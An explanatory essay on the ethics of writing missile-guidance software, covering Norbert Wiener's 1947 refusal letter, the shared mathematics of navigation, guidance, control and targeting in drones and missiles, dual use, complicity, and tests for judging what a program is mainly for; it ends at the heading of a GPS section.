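# The ethics of writing missile-guidance software: dual use, harmless uses and the engineer's responsibility

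## What guidance software does, and the three questions Norbert Wiener raised about it

Guidance software calculates how a moving machine should travel to reach a place or meet a moving object. Engineers use much the same mathematics to write it for parcel drones, airliners, space probes and missiles. The ethical dispute is about whether it is wrong to write such code for a weapons maker, and how far the engineer who writes it is responsible for the deaths the weapon causes.

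An early contribution to that dispute is a letter by Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to The Tufts Daily's *An action in the Tufts tradition* (1999), an engineer who worked on missiles at Boeing wrote to Wiener in 1946 to ask for a copy of a paper. Wiener had written it during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, the government body that organised American weapons research. He refused, and showed his reply to a colleague with a flair for journalism, who told him to send it to the *Atlantic Monthly*. The magazine printed it in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels".

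### The work the engineer wanted

*The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) recounts that in September 1940, when German air raids over Britain were at their peak, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research. He considered computing machines and ciphers before settling on anti-aircraft fire. An aircraft keeps moving while the shell climbs towards it. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) compared the task to shooting flying ducks, where a hunter who aims at the duck hits the air behind it. Geometry supplies part of the correction. For the rest, the gun crew has to estimate where the aircraft will be, based only on where it has already been.

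With the engineer Julian Bigelow, Wiener built trial predictors, electrical devices that took in a curve and put out its continuation. The designs that followed smooth curves best went into violent oscillation when the curve turned a corner. The two men repeated the test and always got the same result, until Wiener concluded that no design could escape it, because a predictor sensitive enough for smooth paths is too sensitive for rough ones. So he looked for the best compromise. Write x(t) for the aircraft's position at time t, h for the flight time of the shell, and p(t) for the forecast that the machine makes at time t of where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. The best predictor, by Wiener's definition, makes this quantity as small as possible:

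mean square error = average over time of [x(t + h) − p(t)]²

The forecast may depend only on positions up to time t. Because the formula squares each miss, a miss of 100 metres counts a hundred times as much as one of 10 metres. Wiener admitted that he chose this measure because it was easy to compute, not for its military significance.

The solution depends on how aircraft typically move, and therefore on how people steer under difficulty. To imitate this, Wiener and Bigelow had an operator chase a spot of light wandering across the ceiling with a second spot, using a crank that felt completely wrong in the hand. They then adjusted the predictor to that operator's habits. It could show the shape of a signal about half a second in advance.

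Their machine was never used in combat. The US Army chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories that was available sooner, the physicist Freeman Dyson writes in The New York Review of Books. Dyson thinks the choice probably had little effect on the war, because neither system could reliably bring down aircraft until 1944, when the army got shells with radar-controlled fuses that set them off near an aircraft.

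The mathematics was used more widely than the machine. The same equations separate a faint signal from noise, a pressing problem in radar, and Wiener's textbook on them (nicknamed the "yellow peril" after its cover) served communications engineers as well as designers of gun controls. Wiener does not name the paper the Boeing engineer wanted in his letter, though this textbook is a likely candidate. The engineer was working on a missile project and wanted something Wiener had written as part of the war effort, and the war work Wiener is known for was a method of shooting down bombers.

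### What Wiener answered

Wiener (1947) began *A Scientist Rebels* by telling the engineer that he was free to ask the government organisation that owned the paper for a copy, but that Wiener would not provide one himself. Wiener makes three separate claims in quick succession in the short letter, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others.

One of Wiener's claims was that guided missiles have no practical use except "to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", and that they do nothing to protect civilians at home. He had a particular missile in mind, "the still imperfect supplement to the atom bomb", which his readers would have recognised. In November 1945 Scientific American's *Wanted* (1945) had reported a forecast by General H. H. Arnold that guided missiles could one day hit a target of a mile square or less anywhere in the world, which is accurate enough to find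 a city and, with an atomic warhead, destroy much of it. The Harvard Crimson (1945) reported in the same month that Ivan Getting, a division head at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, put the chance of an adequate defence against atomic missiles at zero for practical purposes. Wiener's claim raises the question of whether guidance written for weapons has any other use, whether in interceptors, which are guided missiles or drones built to destroy incoming ones, or in civilian machines.

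Wiener's second claim is about the author. Scholars had customarily given information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he argued, "to provide scientific information is not a necessarily innocent act." His reasons were that the atomic scientists had ended up putting unlimited powers into the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust, and that spreading information about a weapon, in the world as it then was, made its use practically certain. He still opposed official secrecy. He thought that if the wartime habit of keeping scientists from talking to one another continued in peacetime, it would lead to their "total irresponsibility", and he would accept no censorship in which he had no part.

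Many people at the time worried about how far someone is responsible for the use of their ideas. In *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, Bridger describes how the physicists who had built the atomic bomb were asking to what extent scientists are responsible for the military applications of their work. In *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, Triclot (2006) points out a further difficulty in Wiener's case. Wiener knew that inventions had long ceased to come from isolated inventors, and it is hard to say what an individual's responsibility amounts to when the invention is collective.

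In his third claim, Wiener conceded that the engineer could get the material elsewhere with enough effort, so "I can only protest pro forma", that is, for form's sake. He was still glad that the paper was hard to find, because this gave him the chance to raise the moral issue in public. He added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". The third question is whether a refusal matters when someone else can supply what was refused. People who think it doesn't matter usually rely on the replaceability argument, which holds that doing harmful work is excusable because someone else would do it anyway.

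Because of this promise, Wiener soon turned down a post at a government computing project in California, as he was sure the armed services would take over its facilities for years. After refusing it, he felt that he could not keep an agreement to speak at a Harvard symposium on computing machines. The symposium ran from 7 to 10 January 1947 and drew 336 representatives of universities, industry and government laboratories. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance co-sponsored it, according to *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947). The organiser, Howard Aiken, crossed out Wiener's name on the printed programmes, and reporters noticed. Wiener had been less strict at an earlier meeting in Princeton, where he lectured on prediction theory knowing that it could have military uses. He had trusted that the abstractness of his talk and the inertia of his colleagues would keep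 it from immediate use.

### Four jobs inside one machine

In everyday speech, "guidance" covers everything that gets a machine to its goal. Engineers divide this work into four jobs, and a drone delivering a parcel to a back garden does all four.

*Navigation* is working out where the drone is and how it is moving. The software combines satellite positioning with motion-sensor readings, and perhaps camera images, into one running estimate of position, speed and heading. *Guidance*, in the strict sense, uses that estimate and the garden's location to work out what path or acceleration will bring the drone there. If a gust pushes the drone ten metres to the east, guidance computes a new path from the new position. *Control* speeds up or slows down the rotors to produce the required path or acceleration. *Targeting* is choosing and recognising the destination, which is first the customer's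 address and then, in the last few metres, the landing mat on the lawn rather than the white tablecloth next door.

Control usually works by negative feedback, which Wiener explained with a ship's gun turret. The system measures the difference between where the gun points and where it should point, and drives the motor until that difference has almost disappeared. This makes the turret respond in much the same way whether its grease is warm or cold and sticky. If the designer amplifies the correction too strongly, the turret overshoots and begins to swing back and forth by itself.

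A moving goal makes guidance harder because the machine has to head for where the goal will be. Wiener faced an extreme form of this problem during the war. Gunners could not steer an anti-aircraft shell after firing it, so all the guidance had to happen beforehand. A missile can correct its course in flight, as can a drone landing on a moving van.

### Dual use, responsibility and the rules of war

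People call guidance software "dual use" in at least three senses. In export control law, which requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technical data abroad, the term refers to things with both civilian and military applications. Biologists and ethicists often mean that something has both good and harmful uses, which is close to what Wiener had in mind when he wrote of "great possibilities for good and for evil" in automatic machinery. In arguments about armaments, the term often means that something can be used for both defence and attack.

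These contrasts are independent of one another. Wiener's predictor was military and defensive, and most people in London in 1940 would have called it good. A drone that a stalker flies past a bedroom window is civilian and harmful. An anti-aircraft gun can protect a city or an invading army, so "defensive" describes how someone uses a weapon as much as how it is built. The term "dual use" is best kept for the civilian and military sense, and "good and harmful uses" for the moral one. Otherwise, an engineer who proves that a program is dual use can seem to have proved that it is harmless.

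"Responsible" is just as ambiguous. Suppose that the delivery drone drops its parcel on a cyclist because a programmer got a plus sign wrong. The programmer is causally responsible, in that her mistake helped to cause the injury, as did the wind and the manager who cut short the tests. She is morally responsible if she deserves blame, which depends on what she knew or should have known, how free she was to act otherwise, and whether she has an excuse. Legal responsibility is what a court or a regulator can impose under the rules in force. The company may have to pay damages even though nobody there deserves blame, and a person may deserve blame for something lawful. With a missile, someone else decides to fire it. Philosophers call responsibility for contributing to another person's wrong *complicity*. Wiener's letter is about moral responsibility, since he conceded that the engineer was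 legally free to get the paper from its owner.

In just-war theory, whether a state is right to go to war is a separate question from whether the people who fight use permissible means. Resisting an invasion is the standard example of a just war, and conquest of an unjust one. A country with a just cause can still fight wrongly, for instance by bombing housing to break the residents' morale, and an aggressor's soldiers can keep to the rules. The central rule of conduct allows attacks on combatants but forbids making civilians a target. An attack on a military target that will foreseeably kill civilians can still be permissible if the harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. On the traditional view, soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill one another. More recent critics deny this right to soldiers who fight for an unjust cause. If the critics are correct, nobody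 can fully judge work on a weapon without judging the war it serves. Wiener's charge of killing civilians indiscriminately does not depend on that dispute, because it concerns the means of fighting. If it is true, using the weapon is wrong even in a just war.

### What contemporaries replied

The *Atlantic*'s editor introduced the letter as typical of the indignation that many American scientists felt at being drawn into rearmament so soon after victory. In Dyson's judgement, it made Wiener, at fifty-two, as famous as he had been as a child prodigy. It also marked the start of a policy that limited his role in the field he had founded. Wiener took no grants from the Department of Defense, and in the 1950s American research in cybernetics, the study of control and communication, was centred on two laboratories with military funding, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against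 Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017).

In *Pure Science*, a two-part column for the Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the letter the credo of "an honest and courageous man" but criticised its reasoning in detail. He argued that nobody can tell in advance which findings will be useful to an army, so a scientist who suppresses some of them seems bound to suppress all new data. He also asked how anyone could condemn killing civilians with missiles but condone killing them by area bombing, although Wiener's letter doesn't defend area bombing. He asked why it should be moral to kill a civilian whom the state has put into uniform but immoral to kill one still in ordinary clothes. He thought it unfair to blame the generals, because scientists, including Einstein, had drawn the military's attention to nuclear fission. He called Wiener's refusal "a brave but utopian gesture"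 because he believed only socialism could remove the causes of modern war. Fenwick added that other people, whom he didn't name, had attacked Wiener with lower moral standards than Wiener's but better logic.

Wiener also had doubts. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a 1947 passage from his book *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he argued that new techniques of automatic control "belong to the age" and that scientists who suppressed them would leave their development to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He proposed instead to explain the work to a large public and to keep his own research to fields such as physiology and psychology, as far as possible from war. In 1949 he published his book on prediction, an enlarged edition of the wartime textbook.

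## Which parts of the code civilian and military machines share

Civilian and military machines share most of their equations and, for drones, some source files. Civilian and military machines almost never share a finished program with all its settings, because engineers have to fit each program to a particular machine and task. Navigation, guidance, control and targeting need very different amounts of fitting. An engineer who works on missiles can answer critics by pointing out that the same code lands parcel drones, but how good this answer is depends on whether "the same code" means equations, source files or a finished program.

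### Navigation: averaging a prediction and a measurement

No sensor gives a drone's exact position. Satellite readings jump about by a few metres. A track calculated from motion sensors is smoother, but its small errors add up until it has drifted well away from the true path. Engineers usually combine such sources with the Kalman filter, which the mathematician Rudolf Kalman described in 1960. Often many times a second, the filter predicts where the vehicle should be, using the last estimate and the laws of motion, and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement.

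Take a drone flying along a straight road. The software predicts that the drone is 100 m from its starting point, and this prediction has a variance of 16. Variance is the average squared error, so the typical error is its square root, 4 m. A satellite reading then puts the drone at 110 m, with a variance of 4 and so a typical error of 2 m. The filter first calculates the gain, which is the fraction of the disagreement by which it will move the estimate:

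gain = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + measurement variance) = 16 ÷ (16 + 4) = 0.8

estimate = 100 + 0.8 × (110 − 100) = 108 m

The new estimate is a weighted average, four-fifths measurement and one-fifth prediction, because the measurement was more precise. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 16 = 3.2, which is lower than that of the satellite reading alone, so including the less precise prediction still improved the estimate. If the satellite reading had been much less precise, with a variance of 64, the gain would have fallen to 0.2 and the estimate to 102 m.

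Then the cycle starts again. If the drone is flying at 10 m/s, the prediction for one second later is 118 m. Its variance will be higher than 3.2, because the speed is also uncertain and the wind may have changed. The next measurement reduces the variance again.

These weights give the smallest expected squared error as long as the errors in the prediction and the measurement are unrelated. Wiener had minimized the same quantity in his anti-aircraft predictor, and Kalman arrived at the filter by taking a new approach to Wiener's problem. Kalman's version needs only the last estimate, its variance and the newest measurement, so a very small computer can run it.

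The first publicly known use of the Kalman filter was civilian. *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) places it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s. Stanley Schmidt, the paper's second author, had to work out how a spacecraft could navigate to the Moon, and he invited Kalman to lecture at Ames. According to NASA, Kalman's solution was for linear problems and the flight to the Moon was a nonlinear one, so Schmidt extended the method. The Federal Aviation Administration later added the extended filter to the systems that track airliners. Engineers also built Kalman filters into Tomahawk cruise missiles and into the navigation systems of American submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

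Engineers also moved between civilian and military work. We Hack the Moon's *Apollo Block II System With Operator George Schmidt* describes another engineer named Schmidt, who applied Kalman filtering to the Apollo spacecraft's motion sensors. After finishing his doctorate in 1971, he turned to Air Force programmes at the Draper laboratory, where his work included electronics requirements for missiles.

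The calculation takes only two positions and two variances as inputs, so it doesn't depend on what the vehicle is carrying. Some filters predict a vehicle's motion from the thrust of its engines, so they need its mass, but a kilogram of blood samples changes the prediction by the same amount as a kilogram of explosive.

The filter's settings, on the other hand, depend heavily on the machine and the manoeuvre. *Autonomous Landing of a Multirotor Micro Air Vehicle* (Borowczyk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) describes landing a drone on the roof of a moving car. The drone measured its own speed partly from camera images of the ground passing beneath it. Once it was above the car, the images showed the roof instead, and the measured speed was wrong. For the landing, the team therefore raised the filter's error setting for this measurement from 0.1 m/s to 10 m/s. This made the variance ten thousand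 times larger, so the filter practically ignored the measurement. An engineer who adapts a Kalman filter to a missile has to make many such adjustments, and has therefore worked on the missile even if every equation came from a textbook.

The same method can estimate another vehicle's motion. The landing software tracked the position, velocity and acceleration of both the car and the drone. Tracking is harder when the other vehicle is trying to get away. In *Towards Safe Mid-Air Drone Interception*, Pliska, Vrba and colleagues (2024) wanted to catch drones whose flight paths they did not know in advance. They ran two filters side by side, one assuming steady velocity and the other steady acceleration, and weighted each by how well it matched the measurements. In nearly all their tests, the combination was more accurate than either filter alone.

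### Guidance: why a constant bearing means a collision

Once the software has estimated where both vehicles are, it has to work out how to bring them together. The most common method for a moving target comes from an observation that sailors use to avoid collisions. Under Rule 7 in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, a crew must assume there is a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel "does not appreciably change".

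Two ships on crossing courses illustrate why. Ship A is 4 km south of the crossing point and sails north at 4 m/s. Ship B is 3 km east of it and sails west at 3 m/s. Both will arrive in 1,000 seconds. After 500 seconds, A is 2 km south of the crossing point and B is 1.5 km east of it. The triangle between the ships and the crossing point now has sides half as long, but its shape is the same. From A's bridge, B stays 37 degrees to the right of the bow and looks larger as it approaches. If B were sailing at 4 m/s instead, its bearing would move from 37 to 27 degrees in those 500 seconds, and B would pass safely ahead.

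The straight line between two vehicles is their line of sight. A crew that wants to avoid a collision turns so that this line rotates. Proportional navigation does the opposite, and turns the vehicle until the line stops rotating. In its standard form, the law is:

a = N × closing speed × line-of-sight rate

Here a is the sideways acceleration the vehicle should produce, and the closing speed is how fast the distance is shrinking. The line-of-sight rate is how fast the line is rotating, in radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees). The designer chooses N, which sets how strongly the vehicle reacts.

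Suppose that a delivery drone is returning to a moving truck. It is closing at 10 m/s, the line of sight is rotating at 0.02 radians per second, or slightly over one degree, and N is 3:

a = 3 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.6 m/s²

This is a sideways acceleration of about one-sixteenth of gravity. If the truck is 100 m away, a rotation of 0.02 radians per second means it is drifting across the drone's view at 2 m/s. Without a correction, the drone would pass the truck ten seconds later at a distance of about 20 m. As the drone turns, the rotation slows and the required acceleration falls. Once the rotation stops, the acceleration is zero and the drone flies straight ahead. The software never has to calculate where the two will meet.

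Missile designers have relied on some form of proportional navigation since at least 1956, according to *Toward Increased Airspace Safety* (Bhattacharya, 2020), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on military interceptor drones, still uses it for the last moments before an interception.

Proportional navigation also describes how some animals move. Biologists had already used it to model the attacks of birds of prey. Pérez-Campanero Antolín and Taylor (2023), in *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons*, tested it on birds that were not chasing anything. They released 12 homing pigeons in a hall where a curtain left two gaps, each about 1.2 m wide, recorded the flights with motion-capture cameras, and simulated them under six candidate steering laws. Proportional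 navigation with a short delay fitted best, with the middle of the gap as the goal. The same law can describe both an attack on prey and a flight through a gap because it depends only on motion relative to the goal, whether the goal is moving or still.

Proportional navigation, a law for homing on a target, would have been of little use for the long-range atomic missile that worried Wiener in 1947. A city does not move, and a ballistic missile steers mainly while its engine is burning, then coasts under gravity. Guidance has to bring it to the right velocity by the time the engine stops. Launching a spacecraft poses a similar problem. In the 1950s, J. Halcombe Laning and Richard Battin at MIT developed a solution called Q-guidance, which engineers used for American ballistic missiles and some civilian space flights.

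### Landing, catching and keeping clear

Borowczyk and colleagues used proportional navigation to guide the drone toward the car. A mobile phone on the car's landing pad sent its satellite position once a second, along with readings from its motion sensors. In a first test, the drone started about 30 m away with only the phone's data to locate the car, and flew a smooth path that ended above it. The team chose this missile-guidance law because, in an earlier comparison of three guidance laws for drones, it had reached the target with the least total acceleration and in the shortest time.

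At close range, however, the guidance law becomes inefficient, so at 6 m from the platform the software switched to a different controller that the team could more easily tune for accuracy and a fast response. The drone settled above the car's roof, came down at a constant speed and cut its motors 20 cm above the pad. On a private race track, it landed on the roof while the car was moving at 30, 40 and 50 km/h.

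Landing is harder than colliding. Two vehicles collide when the distance between them reaches zero, but to land, the drone must also bring its speed relative to the platform close to zero at the same moment. Proportional navigation brings only the distance to zero. Its formula uses the closing speed as a multiplier but does nothing to reduce it. The drone in the worked example would hit its truck at 10 m/s, about as hard as if it had fallen 5 m.

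Much recent research on landing is about this last stage. *Fixed-Time Dynamic Landing of Quadrotors using Adaptive Unscented Kalman Filtering* (2026) explains that a drone has to match the motion of a vehicle or ship while flying through turbulence from its own rotors and from the platform. *Autonomous UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform Using Gated Recurrent Unit Prediction* (2026) describes tests on a platform that moves up and down, and measures success by the vertical speed between drone and platform when they first touch. That speed was below 1 m/s in all 20 contacts.

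An observer can learn more about a machine's purpose from the end of its flight than from its approach. A program that matches speeds is meant to bring the machine down intact. But a program designed to crash the machine may still be civilian. NASA's DART spacecraft, for example, hit an asteroid on purpose.

Engineers also use bearings to prevent collisions. In *An Optimal Bearing-Only-Information Strategy for Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Molloy, Perez and Williams worked out how an unmanned aircraft can avoid a hazard when its only information is the hazard's relative bearing. They treated the encounter as a mathematical game between two moving players and tested their strategy in simulations based on draft safety standards. Two of the three worked at the Australian research arm of Boeing, the company whose engineer had written to Wiener.

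Catching stray drones is another use of proportional navigation. In December 2018, dozens of reported drone sightings near Gatwick Airport, outside London, affected 1,000 flights. Bhattacharya writes that neither the police nor the military captured a drone over 24 hours. The military has jammers and Stinger missiles for this, but Bhattacharya considers both unsuitable for domestic use, where noise and falling debris matter.

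Pliska and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, hung a net below a large drone and guided it towards its target with a modified form of proportional navigation. The standard version has a flaw that is "mostly irrelevant for missiles". When an interceptor has missed and the two aircraft are flying apart on straight paths, the line of sight between them hardly rotates, just as on a collision course. The formula then gives an acceleration near zero, and the interceptor keeps flying the wrong way. Missile designers can usually ignore this because a missile rarely gets a second attempt, but a drone with a net has to be able to turn round and try again.

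The team compared several guidance laws in simulation on 100 flight paths. A version of proportional navigation from the missile literature reached the target at least once on 95 paths. The modified law did so on all 100 and made almost twice as many catches per path. In outdoor tests, the interceptor reached a drone flying at 5 m/s (18 km/h).

This is evidence both for and against the claim that civilian and military machines use the same code. The researchers acknowledge that they started from a missile guidance law, but they had to change it before it worked for their purpose. Bhattacharya's thesis moved further from its military model, using ideas from missile guidance to develop a method for four-rotor drones that is "not usable by missiles".

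### Control: why the purpose makes little difference

Guidance software produces an instruction, such as to accelerate sideways at 0.6 m/s², and control software makes the machine carry it out. A drone with rotors tilts, while a missile or an aeroplane moves its fins or flaps.

Control relies on negative feedback, which means continually correcting an error. Wiener explained it with a gun turret, and a textbook from Pearson introduces it with a furnace thermostat and a car's cruise control. These can correct for an open window or a steep hill without information about the cause.

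The most common recipe is the PID controller, the type that took over at 6 m in the landing study. The letters stand for its three terms, proportional, integral and derivative:

correction = K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of the error

If a drone is hovering 2 m below its intended height and K₁ = 0.5, the proportional term sets a climb rate of 1 m/s. When the drone is only 1 m too low, the rate falls to 0.5 m/s. If a steady downdraught pushes the drone down at 0.5 m/s, the proportional term alone leaves it stuck 1 m too low, because there the climb exactly cancels the downdraught. The integral term adds up the error for as long as it lasts, and this pushes the drone up the last metre. The derivative term reduces the correction when the error is shrinking quickly, which helps prevent overshooting.

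PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has the same structure. An estimator uses the sensor readings to calculate the vehicle's current state, such as its tilt. A controller compares this state with a setpoint, the desired value, and works out a correction. If the setpoint is a position, the controller outputs the tilt and thrust needed to move the drone towards it. A mixer then translates an order such as "turn right" into commands for the individual motors.

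Nothing in this chain records the reason for going to a position. The controller receives a setpoint as a set of coordinates, whether it is above a wheat field or a trench. *Architectural Overview*, an older developer guide from the PX4 project, states that all of the project's vehicles, including boats, "share a single codebase". ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, has flown on survey aircraft and on attack drones. An engineer can truthfully say that, at this layer, civilian and military machines run the same source files.

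The overlap comes from a shared history. *Feedback Control after 1940*, a University of Illinois lecture slide, attributes the later growth of feedback control to wartime work on aiming guns and guiding vehicles, and then to the Cold War and space flight. Civilian autopilots inherited these methods, and cheap civilian autopilots were later used in weapons.

A designer still cannot transfer everything. The three K values that suit one machine can make another unstable. Borowczyk and colleagues tuned theirs in simulation, then adjusted them by hand during flights. The mixer for four rotors is useless on a machine with fins. Bhattacharya explains that a missile, like a fixed-wing aircraft, cannot directly carry out a command to accelerate sideways. A four-rotor drone can do so much more easily because it can tilt in any direction.

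The claim about shared code is therefore most convincing for an ordinary small drone with an explosive attached. Its estimator, controller and mixer may be identical to those of a camera drone, including their settings. The claim is least convincing for a purpose-built missile, which uses the same principles but has a body unlike that of any civilian machine, so engineers have to write or retune most of the program.

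### Targeting: the same program with different data

The car in the landing study was easy to find because it carried a printed pattern, 30 cm square, that the drone's software could recognise, and a phone that kept sending its position. Someone under attack provides neither of these aids. Before a weapon can home on a person or a vehicle, its operators or its software have to find the target, distinguish it from everything nearby and decide that it is something to attack.

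Guidance code can be almost completely separate from the code that finds the target. In the main comparison by Pliska and colleagues, the simulator gave each guidance law the target's true position, with no detector involved. Finding the target turned out to be at least as hard as steering towards it. When the team added a simulated laser scanner and a program that picks out flying objects, the scanner detected the target in only about half of its scans. Under the modified law, the target now passed an average of 73 cm from the centre of the net, compared with 16 cm before, even though it was flying less aggressively.

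A modern recognition program is usually a neural network, which takes in an image and produces a score for each class on a list, such as "car", "dog" or "tree". The scores are meaningless until the network is trained. People collect and label thousands of images, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its scores agree with the labels. Neither the network's design nor the training program depends on what the images show, so the same code can produce a landing-pad detector from images of landing pads or a tank detector from images of tanks.

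The source files of a tank detector and a landing-aid detector can be identical. The detectors differ in their list of classes, their training images and their learned weights. An engineer who says they use the same code may be literally right, but in this layer the military purpose is mostly in the data.

Even a good detector does not settle whether anyone may attack what it has found. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road and 10 of them are military. A detector recognises 9 of the 10 and mistakes only 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles for military ones. Two per cent of 990 is about 20, so roughly two-thirds of the 29 vehicles it flags are civilian. Someone counting traffic can correct for this error, but someone who fires at every flagged vehicle will make about 20 attacks on civilians.

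Whether a strike is permitted also depends on facts that an image of the target doesn't show. A military truck may be carrying wounded soldiers or be parked beside a school. Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive depends on what the attack would achieve, which a recognition score doesn't measure. Someone has to judge this, either at the time of the attack or beforehand by setting rules, and a parcel drone has no equivalent of the software that carries out such rules.

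A delivery drone and a guided missile might use the same program to detect a person, but the code that responds to the detection would follow opposite rules. If a child walks onto the landing mat, the drone has to stop its descent.

Choosing among several targets is another separate task. In Allen's report, a central planner assigns interceptors to incoming drones, and proportional navigation takes over only at the end. The general problem has civilian versions, such as matching a taxi company's vehicles with destinations. A weapon also needs software to arm and set off its warhead, which has no use in a delivery drone or an airliner.

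### The four layers compared

| Layer | What civilian and military machines share | What engineers must change for each machine | What exists only in a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The Kalman filter and the method of combining sensors | Models of motion, choice of sensors, assumed errors | Nothing in the filter itself |
| Guidance | The geometry of constant bearing; proportional navigation | How the flight ends: matching speed to land, trying again after a miss, or keeping clear | The aim of ending the flight in an attack |
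| Control | The feedback loop; in small drones, often the whole autopilot | Controller settings, and the commands to rotors or fins | Little or nothing in an armed civilian drone; programs for the missile's own body in a purpose-built missile |
| Targeting | Recognition networks, training programs and methods of assigning vehicles to goals | Training images, list of classes, acceptable error rate | Classes chosen for attack, rules for permission to strike, and the link to the warhead |

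## How to tell what a piece of software is mainly for

In 2011 Caleb Hearth, who was about to finish a degree in software engineering, took an internship with a US Department of Defense contractor. He joined a team of interns writing a phone app that located Wi-Fi routers. The app recorded the phone's position and the strength of each Wi-Fi signal as the phone moved. Because radio signals weaken with distance, the app could use these readings to estimate where each signal came from. In his conference talk *How I Built Software to Kill People*, Hearth remembers it as possibly the most interesting project he has ever worked on. He says in *Don't Get Distracted* (2018) that it took him months to see that the app would be used to kill people.

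The work gave Hearth plenty to think about. The first version took about seven minutes to produce an answer, and the interns got this down to seconds. Its estimates were off by about 45 feet (14 m) on average. Hearth wrote a program that repeatedly varied the settings and kept the best combinations, and he left it running over a weekend. The average error fell to 10.3 feet (3 m), although he suspected that the settings fit his test data too closely to work as well elsewhere. He had learned these techniques at university, where he was told he would never use them.

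The interns could see three signs of a military purpose. The customer was the Department of Defense. The company's government projects were Top Secret, and the interns, who had no clearance, could not learn what they were. And whenever the team showed the project owner an improvement, he was pleased and then asked, "does it find phones?" The interns put this off because they thought it was an extra feature, and a difficult one, since neither iPhones nor Android phones allowed it without tampering. But people carry their phones with them, unlike their routers, so a customer who keeps asking for phones probably wants to find people.

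Hearth gives several reasons for missing this. His father and grandfather had served in the military, and he thought of soldiers as the good side. A close friend had found him the job, and it paid well. The project owner described the app truthfully but left out what it was for, and Hearth admits he may not have wanted to know.

Hearth inferred that the army would shoot the people it found, but nobody told him so. Mountain rescuers also want to find phones, and armies look for people in order to watch, capture or rescue them as well as to kill them. Hearth thinks his code was probably thrown away. His story is good evidence that a capable engineer can work for months without asking what a program is for, but much weaker evidence that this program was meant to kill.

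He now recommends asking "why?" several times and setting aside time during planning to imagine the worst possible use. Asking "why?" repeatedly would have helped him. Imagining the worst use is less helpful for deciding what a program is *mainly* for, because almost any program that locates or steers something could be put to a terrible use.

### Five tests of main application

A program's main application can mean either the use that best explains why somebody commissioned it and specified it as they did, or the use it mostly gets. If Hearth's inference is right and his code was thrown away, killing was the app's main application only in the first sense, because the app was never used.

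The easiest evidence to get is the designers' stated aim. It works well for the Czech drone with the net. The drone's guidance law came from missile research, but its designers said they wanted to catch other drones, and the rest of the design supports that. The stated aim was less helpful in the case of Hearth's client, because "an app to find Wi-Fi signals" was accurate but did not show what the app was mainly for. Even a complete and honest statement covers only the uses the designers had in mind, and other people use the ArduPilot autopilot to fly attack drones.

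Who paid for a piece of software can show its purpose when the mathematics doesn't. Wiener's equations for continuing a curve could have been about anything, but the government was paying him to work on anti-aircraft fire. This test fails with customers who buy many kinds of things. Hearth points out that the Department of Defense orders both patrol aircraft and wool-blend cloth in a particular shade of blue. The test also fails when civilians have paid for something that an army later buys. Bowne's (2023) doctoral thesis in law, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, describes artificial intelligence as a technology that commercial firms mostly fund and develop for civilian uses, unlike earlier military technologies.

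An engineer can learn more from the requirements by imagining the project without the weapon and seeing which of them lose their purpose. A rule for deciding which vehicles to attack and a command that arms a warhead make no sense without a weapon. This method can raise a false alarm. A requirement to hit an object at full speed suggests a missile, but NASA's engineers needed the same thing for the DART spacecraft. The method can also miss a weapon. A subcontractor asked for a Kalman filter may receive only a list of sensors and their expected errors, which a maker of survey drones could also have sent.

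Then there is the share of actual use that is lethal. This test gives a sensible answer for a mass-market autopilot that a few buyers put into weapons, though the result depends on what one counts. Suppose that 10,000 drones run the same autopilot. Farmers own 9,500 of them and fly each one 200 times a year, and an army flies the other 500 once each, into a target:

lethal share of drones = 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5 per cent

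lethal share of flights = 500 ÷ (9,500 × 200 + 500) ≈ 0.03 per cent

Someone counting deaths would probably attribute nearly all of them to the army's 500 drones. These figures are all correct, so anyone who quotes a percentage has to say what it is a percentage of. The test fails for nuclear missiles. No country has ever fired one in war, so the lethal share of their flights is zero, but that doesn't mean their guidance software is mainly for something else. The test also can't help an engineer decide whether to take a job, because there is no use to measure until the program is finished.

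The last test asks what the work adds to military ability beyond what already exists:

added ability = what the military can do with the work − what it could already do without it

The test measures how much a piece of work matters to an army, which is worth knowing when judging the engineer but doesn't show what the work was for. It correctly separates a real advance in weapons from work like landing a drone on a moving car, which gave missile designers little they needed because they already had the guidance law. But Wiener's predictor also scores close to zero, because the US Army never used it, although it was a device for shooting down aircraft. The Kalman filter scores very high, although its first publicly known use was civilian.

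When the tests disagree, the requirements should usually count most. A client can describe a project vaguely or pay through an intermediary, but he can't get a capability without asking someone to build it. Hearth's client never explained his purpose, but he had to keep asking about phones. The main exception is a client who splits the order among several suppliers or adds the military part himself afterwards.

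The stated aim, the source of funding and the requirements normally all show that guidance software written for a purpose-built missile is mainly for a weapon. The same equations also land parcel drones, but that changes none of this evidence. For a general autopilot, the same three things normally show that it is not mainly for weapons, even if some copies end up in them. The hard cases lie between the two, such as an autopilot company that starts taking requests from an army.

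### GPS: a military system that civilians took over

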